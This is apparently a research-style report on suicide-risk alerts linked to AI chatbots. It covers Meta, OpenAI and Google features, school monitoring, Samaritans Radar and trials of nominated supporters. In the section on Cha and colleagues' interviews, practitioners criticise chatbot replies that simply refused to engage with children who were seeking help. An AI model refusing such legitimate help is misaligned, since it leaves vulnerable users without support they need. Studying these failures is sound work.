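Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that someone is at imminent risk of suicide. This would cover adults as well as teenagers. The company already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025.

That figure shows that a large company can make referrals routinely, but not whether the referrals help. Meta does not report how many of these people were in danger, how many the responders found, or what happened to them afterwards. Friends may see a post and call for help themselves, but only the company sees a chat. A referral based on a chat is therefore more valuable, but also more intrusive, because the person did not choose to tell an audience.

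Police could visit an adult over something they typed to a chatbot, even if that adult has never named a contact. The announcement mentions no way to opt in or out. ConnectSafely points out that Meta has not given details of when or how the system will start.

OpenAI's plan at launch was narrower. In September 2025, the company was working out when to involve police or other emergency services, and its example was an imminent threat to life when it could not reach a parent. As of August 2026, its help page for parents described no such step for self-harm. Contacting emergency services only when the company can't reach a parent makes sense for a teenager with a capable parent at home, but it does little for one whose parent is the problem, because the company would reach that parent and stop there.

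### Google and other companies

Google had not released parent alerts for Gemini by early November 2026. In *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) reported finding unreleased text for such alerts in Google's Android app. A banner would tell the child that safety notifications are on and that a parent will be told if Gemini detects "chats related to hurting yourself". They did not find what the parent would receive, and unreleased features sometimes never launch. For now, Google relies on filters for younger users and on helplines. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* describes a change that directs users to a support hotline when a conversation suggests a potential crisis.

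Schenck and AssembleDebug worry that the banner could stop teenagers from mentioning self-harm, which would leave parents knowing even less. ChatGPT's warning to adults raises the same problem, but a child using Gemini might see the banner before typing anything. Google should still keep the banner, but could reduce this risk by also telling teenagers what their parents will not see.

Other companies try to keep minors out. ABC News reports that Anthropic limits its chatbot Claude to adults and disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. Character.AI, which offers role-playing characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. A company with an age limit doesn't have to decide what to tell parents. But if a 15-year-old gets past the limit undetected, the company will assume the user is an adult and won't alert a parent.

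### Consent when the recipient is a parent

Unlike an adult, a teenager on ChatGPT or Instagram can't choose an aunt, a football coach or a school counsellor as their trusted contact. They can only accept or refuse a parent's invitation, and that parent may own the phone and be standing beside them when it arrives.

Most people would not want a company to need a 13-year-old's free and informed consent before telling her mother that she may be in danger. Parents make many decisions for their children, and clinicians who treat adolescents commonly break confidentiality when a life is at risk. These alerts are therefore justified mainly by the parent's responsibility for the child. The teenager's acceptance is closer to what paediatricians call assent, a child's agreement to something an adult has authorised, than to consent.

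That justification is weaker for older teenagers. The same rules cover a 13-year-old and someone a week short of 18, who will soon be able to choose any willing adult, or nobody. It also depends on the recipient being a responsible parent. OpenAI describes no check that the adult who links to a teenager's account is a parent or guardian, so that adult could be an older cousin the teenager trusts or someone who is grooming them.

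Companies could give teenagers more choice while still alerting parents. When a parent and teenager link their accounts, the service could ask the teenager to name a second adult they trust to receive the same alerts, much as suicidal adolescents have named supportive adults in psychiatric trials. This would not protect the teenager from an abusive parent, who would still be alerted, but another adult would at least know to check on them.

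### When a parent can help, and when a parent is the danger

Unlike a chatbot or a helpline, parents can stay in the room overnight, make the house safer and take a child to hospital. In many places a teenager can't easily arrange or pay for treatment without them. Larry Magid, who heads the online safety group ConnectSafely and had urged Meta to adopt the alerts, argues in Meta's announcement that teenagers have a right to privacy but parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm. If the home is safe, that is hard to dispute, because a teenager can recover from anger about a broken confidence.

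*Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of what can go wrong. It draws on interviews with 19 US practitioners who work with children in difficult homes, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. Each saw two or three invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot, drawn from 12 scenarios that included abuse, eating disorders and mental health problems. The practitioners said how they would respond themselves and whether the chatbot's replies would leave the child better or worse off.

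Most of the practitioners wanted a chatbot to lead children towards human support, and they criticised replies in which it simply refused to engage. Several also objected when it assumed that the nearest adult was safe. In one scenario, a child's mother might have been misusing drugs, and a practitioner feared that talking to her could expose the child to more harm. Another said that if a child without enough food asked a parent with an addiction for help, the parent might hear the request as an accusation. A third warned that telling parents about a pregnancy could be life-threatening in some communities.

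The practitioners did not always agree. When a chatbot told a child to speak to their mother, one practitioner thought this advice could be very dangerous and another endorsed it. A company's reviewer deciding whether to alert a parent faces the same uncertainty, usually with less experience of such families and without being able to ask the child anything.

School staff are mandatory reporters, meaning the law requires them to report suspected abuse. One practitioner also advised against telling children this because she thought it would frighten many of them out of seeking help. Her view supports the worry about Gemini's banner, but it is one person's judgement rather than evidence of how children behave.

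In discussing OpenAI's Trusted Contact, Cha and colleagues warn that a guardian who monitors a user could be the perpetrator of the harm. This concern is stronger for parent alerts, because an adult can avoid naming an abuser as their contact. The interviews have clear limits as evidence on parent alerts. They took place in July and August 2025, before OpenAI or Meta had launched any such alerts, so the practitioners were judging a chatbot's advice rather than a message sent to a parent. Each exchange was also only one message and one reply, and several of the researchers work for Microsoft.

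A child who follows bad advice to confide in a parent can still choose when to speak and what to say, or stop halfway. An alert takes away that control, so the danger the practitioners saw in the advice would probably be greater with an alert.

An alert could indirectly lead parents to discover that their child is gay, bisexual or transgender. Neither OpenAI nor Meta says it tells parents about a child's sexuality or gender identity. But a parent who learns that their son may be suicidal will ask why, and may demand his phone. If he has been asking a chatbot how to come out, the parent could read those messages in the chat history. Gay, bisexual and transgender teenagers report suicidal thoughts more often than their classmates, so they are likely to make up a disproportionate share of both the correct alerts and the harmful ones.

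A reviewer who reads that a girl is afraid of her father should be able to withhold the alert to him and send the case to a child protection service or crisis team. OpenAI and Meta could allow this now, but neither company's published description includes such an exception. Their internal rules may include one, though teenagers who need it can't know that.

### Evidence from school monitoring software

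No one appears to have published results from parent alerts, so the closest evidence comes from schools. Products such as Gaggle and GoGuardian scan what students write on school accounts and devices, and alert school staff to signs of suicide, violence or abuse. Gaggle's employees review flags before sending them to a school, as Meta's reviewers do before an alert goes to a parent.

False alarms are common even with that review. In August 2025, the Associated Press published an analysis of records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework. The records also cover nudity and violence, so they don't give a positive predictive value for suicide risk. Still, they suggest that companies shouldn't count on human review to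 remove most mistakes. Teenagers also use chatbots for homework, and some assignments, such as an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, involve discussing suicide.

A false alarm can be frightening. Ellen Barry reported in The New York Times in December 2024 that police in Connecticut had woken a family around midnight to check on a 17-year-old girl because software had flagged a poem she had written years earlier. Her mother called the visit one of the worst experiences of her daughter's life.

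There is also evidence that monitoring outs students. In March 2025, The Seattle Times and the Associated Press described nearly 3,500 unredacted student documents that the school district in Vancouver, Washington, had released to reporters. At least six students had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender, or about gender dysphoria, which is distress over a mismatch between a person's body and their gender. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Together, the documents and the survey show that the risk is real, but the survey can't show how many students were outed, because a whole class may know about the same one.

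Some students got help they might not otherwise have had. Barry also described a case in Neosho, Missouri, in which a police officer woke a mother at night because software had flagged her daughter's message to a friend about a plan for suicide. The girl got emergency care. Her case makes it hard to conclude that schools should never have such a system.

Other outcomes are harder to classify. The Associated Press reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law that permits psychiatric examination without consent. Some of those children may be alive because they were hospitalised, and others may have suffered a trauma that a conversation with a counsellor could have prevented, but the total does not show how many were in each group.

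Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND looked for better evidence in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023). School staff told them that monitoring software had identified at-risk students whom nobody would otherwise have noticed. But the RAND team found no research that had comprehensively examined the software's effect on youth suicide prevention. The accounts of rescues are credible, but nobody knows how often rescues happen compared with harms.

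In schools, a member of staff also stands between the software and the family. A good counsellor can speak to the student first, find out that the poem is old, or learn that a call home would be dangerous. The companies' alerts go straight to the parent, but they disclose less. School staff often see what the student wrote, while a parent alerted by a company gets only a general warning. The school evidence may therefore overstate how much the companies' alerts reveal and understate the harm that can follow when the wrong adult hears first.

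### What the law requires

California and New York both require chatbot companies to refer users to crisis services, but neither of the laws described here requires them to tell a family member.

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators may not let these chatbots engage with users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, users who express suicidal thoughts must receive a notification referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made.

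The law has extra protections for minors, such as reminders to take a break, but as signed in October 2025 it did not require operators to notify parents. Its annual reports will show the number of referrals but not whether anyone called the helpline. This gap is significant because none of the respondents in Ajmani and colleagues' survey reported contacting one.

New York's law on AI companions, Article 47 of the state's General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 lifeline. Here too the notification goes to the user, so a company that alerts parents in either state does more than the law requires.

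Canada has not yet enacted its version. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, and a House of Commons committee was still holding hearings in early December (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). Under the bill, chatbot services would have to "implement emergency measures in crisis situations" (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). Global News describes these measures as crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence (*Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*). A guide on refdesk.ca (2026) interprets the duty as interrupting the conversation and directing the user to crisis services, which would be close to the American approach.

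The government's summary does not mention notifying parents or other relatives. That could still change. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts changes to the bill, and Geist told the committee that the bill leaves many issues to later regulations. If Canadian lawmakers add a duty to notify parents, they should put the exception for dangerous homes in the same clause, because a company facing penalties for not notifying parents would have a strong incentive to send the alert even when the home is dangerous.

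## Samaritans Radar and alerts sent without consent

Samaritans Radar, a British app from 2014, searched people's Twitter posts for signs of distress and emailed any of their followers who had signed up, without asking or telling the people who wrote the posts. ChatGPT, by contrast, can alert a teenager's parent only after the teenager has agreed to link their accounts. Samaritans Radar ran for only nine days, but its critics raised many of the objections that alerts from AI assistants now face.

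### How Radar worked

Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, launched Radar on 29 October 2014. A Twitter user could activate it in two steps, and it then checked the public tweets of everyone that user followed against a list of words and phrases. The BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* gives examples, including "depressed", "hate myself", "help me" and "need someone to talk to". When a tweet matched, Radar emailed the user a link to it and guidance on offering support. In its press release, Samaritans (2014) described this as giving friends a second chance to see a worrying tweet they might have missed.

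The app's reach grew quickly because it monitored everyone each subscriber followed. By 2 November it had about 3,000 subscribers and was reportedly tracking more than 1.64 million accounts, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014). That is more than 500 accounts for each person who had chosen to take part.

The monitored people could not choose who received alerts about them, because anyone can follow a public Twitter account. They could ask Samaritans to exclude them, but only if they had heard of the app. The technology writer Adrian Short objected in a petition to Twitter, *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), that the charity would still keep a record of who had opted out. He argued that the app would be acceptable only if people explicitly opted in.

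Twitter welcomed the app at launch, but many of its users did not. Digiday (2014) reported about 15,000 tweets with the app's hashtag within days, most of them negative. Samaritans says on its website that it suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently on 10 March 2015.

### Public posts and private judgements

The charity's main defence was that Radar revealed nothing new. Its policy director, Joe Ferns, told the BBC that the app picked up only public tweets "that you would have seen anyway" (quoted by the Oxford Uehiro Centre). The idea behind the app was reasonable, since a tweet posted at 3am may be far down a friend's screen by breakfast, and some people post in the hope that someone will respond.

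Samaritans also cited a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of tweets suggesting suicide risk and suicide rates. But a link between the two rates does not show that a list of phrases can identify which individuals are in danger.

Critics accepted that the tweets were public but thought the app still raised privacy issues. *Looking out for each other online* (Brownlie, 2018) quotes an academic who compared it to a video camera in his office window, which would raise privacy issues even though what people do in the street below is public. Another blogger pointed out that friends can have a private conversation in a pub. Twitter users could also make a tweet more or less visible, for example by where they placed the @ sign.

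The digital rights group EDRi said that the app's conclusions about a person could count as new personal data, which is probably the better argument. If someone tweets "I hate myself", a suicide-prevention charity's warning that they may be struggling to cope is information they did not publish.

### Stalkers, song lyrics and people who might leave

In a petition that gained 1,253 supporters, Short warned that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to step up abuse when their targets were at their lowest. Abusers could already read the tweets, but the app would monitor them automatically and send an alert when a target seemed vulnerable. After the launch, Samaritans suggested that the app could be aimed at people who used Twitter to keep in touch with friends. One blogger proposed limiting alerts to pairs of users who followed each other. That would have excluded many strangers, but the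 person being monitored would still not have consented.

The phrase list also matched song lyrics and film quotes. Digiday, citing The Register, reported that only 4% of flagged tweets were genuine. If so, subscribers received 24 false alerts for each real one, and some would soon have stopped opening them. The figure is rough, since it is unclear how anyone decided which tweets were genuine, but a low figure is unsurprising because people tweet "help me" about homework far more often than about suicide.

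Some people with mental illness who relied on Twitter for company and support said the app would make them censor themselves or leave, which could have cut them off from that help. Short also feared that people who felt Samaritans was spying on them would stop calling its helpline.

Some evidence on that last fear comes from a survey of 317 users of the charity's email service, which researchers carried out in March and April 2015, around the time Radar closed for good. According to the summary Samaritans published, only 2 to 3% actively distrusted the charity to respect their confidentiality, anonymity and right to make their own decisions. This suggests that Radar did not destroy trust among the people who still used the service. But the survey would have missed anyone whom the app had put off writing to Samaritans.

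### What the Information Commissioner's Office concluded

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, told Samaritans in a letter on 19 December 2014 that the app had risked causing distress and "was unlikely to be compliant" with the Data Protection Act. Jon Baines, a data protection specialist, obtained the letter through a freedom of information request and published it on his blog, Information Rights and Wrongs, in *ICO: Samaritans Radar failed to comply with Data Protection Act* (2015). His headline is stronger than the ICO's conclusion.

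Much of the dispute was about whether Samaritans was a data controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data and carries the main legal duties. The charity denied being a controller in a statement quoted in Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014). It added that if it were one, exemptions would probably apply because "vital interests" were at stake.

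The ICO disagreed about the charity's role, finding that Samaritans had determined the app's purpose by setting it up and promoting it, even though an outside agency had built and hosted it. The app stored Twitter IDs and flagged tweets that were easy to link to real people. Because the app was meant to find people who might be suicidal, the ICO thought it highly likely that some of this information concerned their mental health, which the law protected more strictly.

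Samaritans had also argued that it could use the information because people had deliberately made it public. The ICO replied that organisations must still handle public information fairly, in ways people would reasonably expect. Few people would expect a phrase in a tweet to trigger an email about them from Samaritans, and the charity's good reputation would give that email more weight than the tweet had. Samaritans had not carried out a full privacy impact assessment, and most of the app's testers had some connection to the project. The ICO advised organisations not to collect information if they were unsure what people would expect and could not ask their permission.

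The letter does not address the charity's strongest legal defence, the "vital interests" argument. Many people would accept a breach of privacy that saved a life, but it is hard to see how an exemption for emergencies could cover Radar, which had to monitor over a million people, nearly all of them in no danger, to find the few who might be.

The ICO acknowledged that Samaritans had responded quickly to the concerns, and it had received no complaints showing that anyone had suffered damage and distress. The lack of complaints offers limited reassurance, because people did not know when the app had sent an alert about them. Someone whose ex-partner turned up after an alert would have had no reason to connect the visit with Radar.

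### What people think of being watched for suicide risk

Brownlie conducted the most detailed study of the reaction to Radar. She collected 6,540 tweets about the app from the two weeks after its launch and analysed 34 blogs linked in the 100 most shared and liked tweets. The bloggers included mental health writers, activists, academics and journalists. Some doubted that the people who received alerts could help. One asked whether people who knew very little about mental health would know enough to call an ambulance if they woke up to a worrying email. Others thought a real friend would not need an app to notice.

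Brownlie's most useful finding is that some bloggers posted about distress only to be among people who understood, which she calls "quiet public disclosure". Samaritans had assumed that such posts were calls for help. The University of Sheffield's *Emotional distress*, which summarises the wider project, adds that some people choose a public setting to avoid a response aimed at them. One blogger said she would never tweet "I can't go on", however suicidal she felt, and would consciously avoid any trigger words. Alerts could therefore intrude on people who were coping by talking and miss others in more danger.

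These views circulated most widely, but they may not have been the most common. People who might have welcomed an alert had less reason to write about it, and Brownlie did not try to measure how many people agreed with the bloggers.

Surveys suggest that many people accept detection in principle but are much less willing to have it done to them without being asked. For *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019) surveyed 183 UK social media users, 114 of whom had had depressive symptoms serious enough to make them consider seeking help. They asked about software that would scan Facebook posts for signs of depression to target adverts for mental health services.

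| Response | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| Support the use of such software in general | 60.0% |
| Would consent to it for their own posts | 43.9% |
| Would be comfortable with it without their explicit consent | 15.3% |

An advert is also far less intrusive than an email to a follower, so support for something like Radar might well have been lower. On the other hand, the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke while the survey was open, which probably made people warier of Facebook in particular. Of the 44 participants who answered a question about very low moods, 33 said they posted less at those times, so a detector would have fewer posts to analyse.

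A smaller survey found mixed views. In *The steps that young people and suicide prevention professionals think the social media industry and policymakers should take to improve online safety*, 29 of 43 young people agreed that companies should use AI to identify users at risk of suicide or self-harm. But 16 agreed that companies should not use AI to detect risk and intervene, because it is unethical. At least two must have agreed with both statements. Neither statement mentioned alerting a friend.

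In *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*, Mikal and colleagues (2016) found that focus groups of US Twitter users were also divided over singling out individuals. Some feared the stigma of a depression label, while others thought detection might catch signs that friends ignore. One man admitted that he unfollowed people who posted vaguely about how terrible their lives were, and a woman wished for an "eye-roll button". Radar's designers had assumed that friends missed such posts, but an alert would not change the response of friends who already see them and turn away.

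### What a nominated contact changes

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact reverses Radar's central design choice by having the user nominate a contact, who must then accept. This answers the objection about consent and prevents strangers from volunteering to receive alerts, but a controlling partner could still insist on being nominated.

Detection has also improved since 2014. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026) tested a mental health chatbot that flagged all 58 conversations containing active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of 309 that clearly did not. Yet if 0.15% of users were at risk, as in the example in the first section, only about 19% of the flags from a detector with those error rates would be correct. Human review is therefore still necessary, but participants in the survey by Ford and colleagues were even less comfortable with a person analysing their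 posts than with an algorithm doing so.

A false alert from ChatGPT is worse in one respect than one from Radar. Radar's subscribers could open the tweet and see that it was, for example, a song lyric, but a trusted contact sees no transcript and has to rely on OpenAI's judgment. The conversation was also private, so OpenAI can't argue that the contact could have seen the words anyway. Its case for sending the notice therefore depends much more on the user's consent than Radar's did.

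Users may forget that they gave this consent. The 2026 chatbot study also interviewed participants whom a clinician had contacted after they reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. They appreciated the contact but were surprised by it, including some who remembered reading that it might happen. Several wanted a more explicit warning. OpenAI warns users when it flags a conversation. It could also remind them every few months who their trusted contact is and what it would tell that person.

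Radar's history also suggests that companies should consult the people they plan to monitor. Samaritans had taken advice from academic experts, but the people it planned to monitor were the ones who saw what was wrong. OpenAI credits clinicians, researchers and mental health organisations with guiding Trusted Contact. Its launch post doesn't mention people who have been suicidal, who would be the best people to ask whether the feature would make them say less.

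Radar had one advantage over an opt-in feature in that it could reach people who would never have signed up. Meta's planned referrals to emergency services would also reach these people, without alerting stalkers, but would not resolve the objection about consent. If Meta goes ahead, it should at least tell users plainly about the referrals before they start confiding in its chatbot.

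## Trials in which suicidal patients name their own supporters

The Youth-Nominated Support Team (YST), a University of Michigan programme, is the closest thing in psychiatry to a trusted contact for suicide risk. Teenagers leaving a psychiatric hospital choose the adults who will support them, whereas anyone on Twitter could appoint themselves to receive Samaritans Radar's alerts. Mental health professionals then train the chosen adults and stay in touch with them for three months. Psychologist Cheryl King and her colleagues have tested the programme in two randomised trials.

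### How the programme works

The fullest description is in CrimeSolutions' *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II (YST-II)*, a profile from a US government register of evaluated programmes. YST-II was for 13- to 17-year-olds who had attempted suicide or had serious suicidal thoughts in the previous four weeks. An intervention specialist helped each teenager choose caring adults from their family, school or neighbourhood. The specialist then agreed with the family on how to approach these adults and invited them.

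The programme's page, University of Michigan Medical School's *Youth-Nominated Support Team*, adds that a parent or guardian must approve every nomination. This is a sensible check on unsafe adults, but it also lets a controlling father veto the aunt his daughter trusts most.

Each supporter attended a session of about an hour. The specialist explained the teenager's diagnosis and treatment plan, the warning signs of imminent danger, how to reach emergency services and how to talk with the teenager. Supporters then tried to contact the teenager every week. They asked about recent activities, listened to worries, helped solve problems and encouraged the teenager to keep going to treatment. These contacts had no prescribed length.

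The specialist also phoned each supporter weekly. Specialists were psychologists, social workers or psychiatric nurses with at least three years' experience with adolescents and families. They had 12 hours of training in the programme, passed an exam and met a supervisor every week. The researchers recorded the sessions with supporters to check that the specialists followed the manual.

The second trial involved a lot of human contact. Teenagers nominated an average of 3.4 adults each, and University of Michigan's *Fewer deaths seen among young adults who got extra adult support* reports that 656 of those adults, just under three per teenager, received weekly calls. If every call took place, staff made nearly 40 calls to supporters for each teenager over the three months.

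About three-quarters of the teenagers named a parent, which is mildly reassuring about the parental alerts that OpenAI and Meta send. But the rest left their parents off the list even though a parent had to approve it, and an alert sent only to a parent would reach someone those teenagers had not chosen.

The first version of YST let teenagers nominate one person of their own age. The second allowed only adults, which protects other teenagers from a frightening responsibility but may exclude the people who know most. *Additional Value of Peer Informants in Psychological Autopsy Studies of Youth Suicides* (Looijmans, van Bergen and colleagues, 2021) compared interviews with parents and with friends or siblings after 16 suicides in the Netherlands. In six cases, the friend or sibling had noticed different suicide-related signals from those the parents had noticed. The parents had suggested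 whom to interview, so the study may have missed friends they did not know about. A teenager's friend could still give an adult supporter useful information without carrying the role alone.

### Little effect in the first year

King, Kramer and colleagues (2006), in *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)*, randomly assigned 289 suicidal adolescents in psychiatric hospitals to usual treatment with or without the programme. After six months, the programme had made no overall difference to suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, emotional symptoms or related problems in daily life.

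Girls who received the intervention reported a larger fall in suicidal thoughts than other girls, but only when the researchers analysed participants by the treatment they had actually received. This is weaker evidence than comparing everyone as originally assigned, because families who complete a programme may differ from those who don't. A second benefit for girls, that their mood interfered less with daily life, appeared in both analyses. *A Further Look at Therapeutic Interventions for Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm* (Iyengar, Snowden and colleagues, 2018) lists 236 participants after dropouts, so the trial lost almost a fifth of its sample.

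In a second, larger trial, *Youth-Nominated Support Team–Version II for Suicidal Adolescents*, King, Klaus and colleagues (2009) assigned 223 adolescents to usual treatment plus the programme and 225 to usual treatment alone, and followed them for a year. The programme again had no effect on suicide attempts and no lasting effect on suicidal thoughts. Among adolescents who had made several previous attempts, suicidal thoughts fell faster over the first six weeks with the programme than with usual treatment alone, a small-to-moderate effect. Among the others, daily functioning improved slightly more with the programme at three and twelve months.

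The six-week result is plausible, because the weeks after leaving hospital are dangerous and the supporters were active then. But researchers who examine several outcomes in several subgroups will usually find some difference by chance. Across the two trials, extra support from chosen adults appears to have done the adolescents no detectable harm and, on the most important measures, little detectable good within a year.

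### Fewer deaths more than a decade later

The programme became well known through a result published ten years after the second trial's first report. King, Arango and colleagues looked up all 448 participants in the US National Death Index, 11 to 14 years after they had entered hospital (*Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*, 2019). The staff who matched the records did not know which group each participant had been in. Thirteen people in the usual-treatment group had died, compared with two in the programme group. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019) breaks the deaths down by cause.

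| Cause of death | Usual treatment (225 people) | Programme added (223 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-related | 9 | 0 |
| Suicide | 3 | 1 |
| Traffic accident | 1 | 0 |
| Homicide | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 (5.8%) | 2 (0.9%) |

People in the usual-treatment group died at an estimated 6.62 times the rate of people in the programme group (hazard ratio 6.62, 95% confidence interval 1.49 to 29.35). The interval is wide, so the data are compatible with a death rate anywhere from about 1.5 to 29 times as high.

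The interval is so wide because only 15 people died. With three more deaths in the programme group, the count would have been five there against 13 in the comparison group, and a simple comparison of proportions would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also had not named deaths from all causes as a main outcome when they planned the trial. They had already examined many other outcomes, mostly without finding an effect, so this one could be a chance finding. Arnold Ventures calls the trial well conducted but warns of a possible false positive for this reason. In *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality*, the Suicide Prevention Resource Center says that so few deaths make it very difficult to draw conclusions.

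The study assigned people to the programme at random, which is the main safeguard against the two groups differing from the start. The claim in the university's press release that the study cannot show cause and effect is therefore a little too cautious. The more serious doubt is whether the result arose by chance.

It is also unclear how three months of support could prevent deaths years later, when it had barely changed suicidal thoughts by the end of the first year. King suggests that small early benefits may have built on one another. In the first year, participants in the programme group attended more psychotherapy sessions (26.2 against 22.5) and more medication appointments (9.4 against 8.5), and twice as many had outpatient treatment for drugs or alcohol (12.1% against 6.0%). The last difference is the most interesting, since most of the gap in deaths was drug-related. But the programme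 group had also reported more drug and alcohol use at the start, so more of them may have needed treatment. And more appointments don't necessarily make people safer. Iyengar and colleagues describe another trial, in which a family session in the emergency department got more young people into outpatient care, but there was no sign that the care reduced their depression or suicidal behaviour.

The difference in confirmed suicides, three against one, was not statistically significant. Some drug deaths may have been unconfirmed suicides, and adding drug deaths of unknown intent makes the count eight against one, a significant difference. That makes the result more relevant to suicide prevention, though it still depends on nine deaths.

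The clinic Valera Health presents the programme with more confidence. Its page *Youth Nominated Support Team* advertises an "80% Reduction in Suicide Deaths" and cites the 2019 paper. Even taken at face value, a fall from three suicides to one is a reduction of about two-thirds.

CrimeSolutions rated the programme "No Effects" in 2014 and raised it to "Promising" in 2020 because of the mortality results. "Promising" is about right if it means that someone should repeat the trial, which nobody appears to have done at close to the original size.

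### Smaller studies since

The newer studies adapt the programme to other groups, and most are too small to show whether it saves lives. The most relevant one tests a version for people aged 12 to 25 at high risk of psychosis. UC Irvine describes a planned randomised pilot at four clinics. Tundra Space's *Youth Nominated Support Team*, which reproduces the trial's registration, lists an enrolment of 70 and a completion date of November 2026. The pilot could show whether young people who may be growing suspicious of others will name any supporters.

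The university has also finished a study of eYST, a web-based version of YST, but does not seem to have published the results. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the study as *Digital Youth-Nominated Support Team (YST) Program*. Decentrialz lists a study that combines eYST with cognitive behavioural therapy for 15 Black adolescents and has no comparison group. *Adapting Youth Nominated Support Team (YST) to Prevent Suicide*, also listed by Decentrialz, is for young people on probation and compares their use of treatment with earlier records of similar young people. Acute Youth Connect, a related network programme for adolescents leaving psychiatric care, ended early with 19 participants, according to Syfrah.

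*Community-based mental health interventions for reducing youth suicidal thoughts and behaviours* (Barker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pooled controlled studies of programmes outside clinics and found lower odds of both suicidal thoughts and attempts. The programmes were mainly school courses, online lessons and family training, all of which ask far more of people than reading one message. The review therefore does not show whether messaging a trusted contact would have a similar effect.

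### Safety plans for adults

Adults have no equivalent of the YST trials. The nearest common practice is the safety plan developed by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown. A clinician first asks the patient to describe a recent crisis, which helps the patient see how the danger rose and then passed, and which signs came first. Together they then write a short plan with six steps:

1. Warning signs that a crisis may be starting.
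2. Things the patient can do alone to cope.
3. People and places that offer distraction.
4. People the patient can ask for help.
5. Professionals and services to contact in a crisis.
6. Ways to make the surroundings safer.

The third and fourth steps separate two kinds of help that a trusted contact combines. In the third step, a colleague may keep the patient company on a bad evening without being told that the patient is suicidal, while the people in the fourth step know, or will learn, that the patient is in danger. The patient decides whom to call and how much to tell them. A clinician can also ask whether a person on the list is likely to answer the phone, and whether that person has made things worse before.

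A written safety plan can reveal that its owner is suicidal to anyone who finds it. *Integrating safety planning, problem-solving therapy and peer support for suicide prevention* describes a plan adapted for adolescents with HIV in Malawi, where the team left the word "suicide" off the card for this reason. With OpenAI's notice to a contact, by contrast, the user cannot ask for company without disclosing why.

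The best-known evidence for safety plans is a 2018 study of US veterans by Stanley, Brown and colleagues. Some emergency departments gave suicidal patients a safety plan and had professionals phone them several times after they went home, while others provided usual care. Over the next six months, patients who received the plan and calls were less likely to show suicidal behaviour and more likely to attend outpatient mental health care. The researchers did not randomise patients or hospitals, so differences between the hospitals may explain part of the result. The calls, rather than the plan, may explain another part.

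Nuij and colleagues pooled six controlled studies of safety plans and similar interventions in a 2021 meta-analysis. They too found less suicidal behaviour but no clear effect on suicidal thoughts. Some of the studies, including the veterans' study, were not randomised. Pooling makes the estimate more precise but can't remove a bias that the studies share. Safety plans probably help, and they are cheap enough to be worth offering on this evidence. It is not known how much of the benefit comes from naming people to call.

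Trials of other treatments show why it is hard to find out whether having a contact helps. Psychiatric News (2024) reports on a trial of two kinds of therapy by video for 96 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. Before treatment began, clinicians helped patients write a safety or crisis plan, looked up the nearest emergency room and took the name of someone nearby who could check on them. Because clinicians did this for both therapies, the comparison can't show what having a contact added.

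### What a single message leaves out

Like these programmes, ChatGPT's Trusted Contact lets the person at risk choose who will help. That is an important element of the programmes, but Trusted Contact has much less of the others.

| | YST | Safety plan | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with choosing | A specialist helps and a parent approves | A clinician helps | Written advice |
| Preparing the supporter | About an hour with a professional | Usually left to the patient | An invitation and help pages |
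| What prompts contact | A weekly routine | The patient asks | A notice after a flagged conversation |
| Backup for the supporter | A weekly call from a professional | None as standard | Written advice and links |

The third row shows the largest difference. YST supporters got in touch every week whether or not anything was wrong, so a call did not signal an alarm, and they could notice changes for themselves. A trusted contact may have had no particular reason to call for months before hearing that the user may be suicidal. The YST trials therefore provide evidence about regular contact with prepared adults, but little about alerts, which the programme did not depend on.

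Village, an app from New Zealand, is closer to what a technology company might offer. *Acceptability and Feasibility of "Village," a Digital Communication App for Young People* (Thabrew, Kumar and Steadman, 2023) reports a trial with people aged 16 to 25 who were in treatment and had low mood, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Each could invite one to five friends or relatives, called buddies. The app guided users to say how they felt and what support they wanted, and coached buddies on how to reply. If it detected words suggesting danger, it alerted the user but not the buddies, and offered the user a helpline or, during the trial, contact from the research team.

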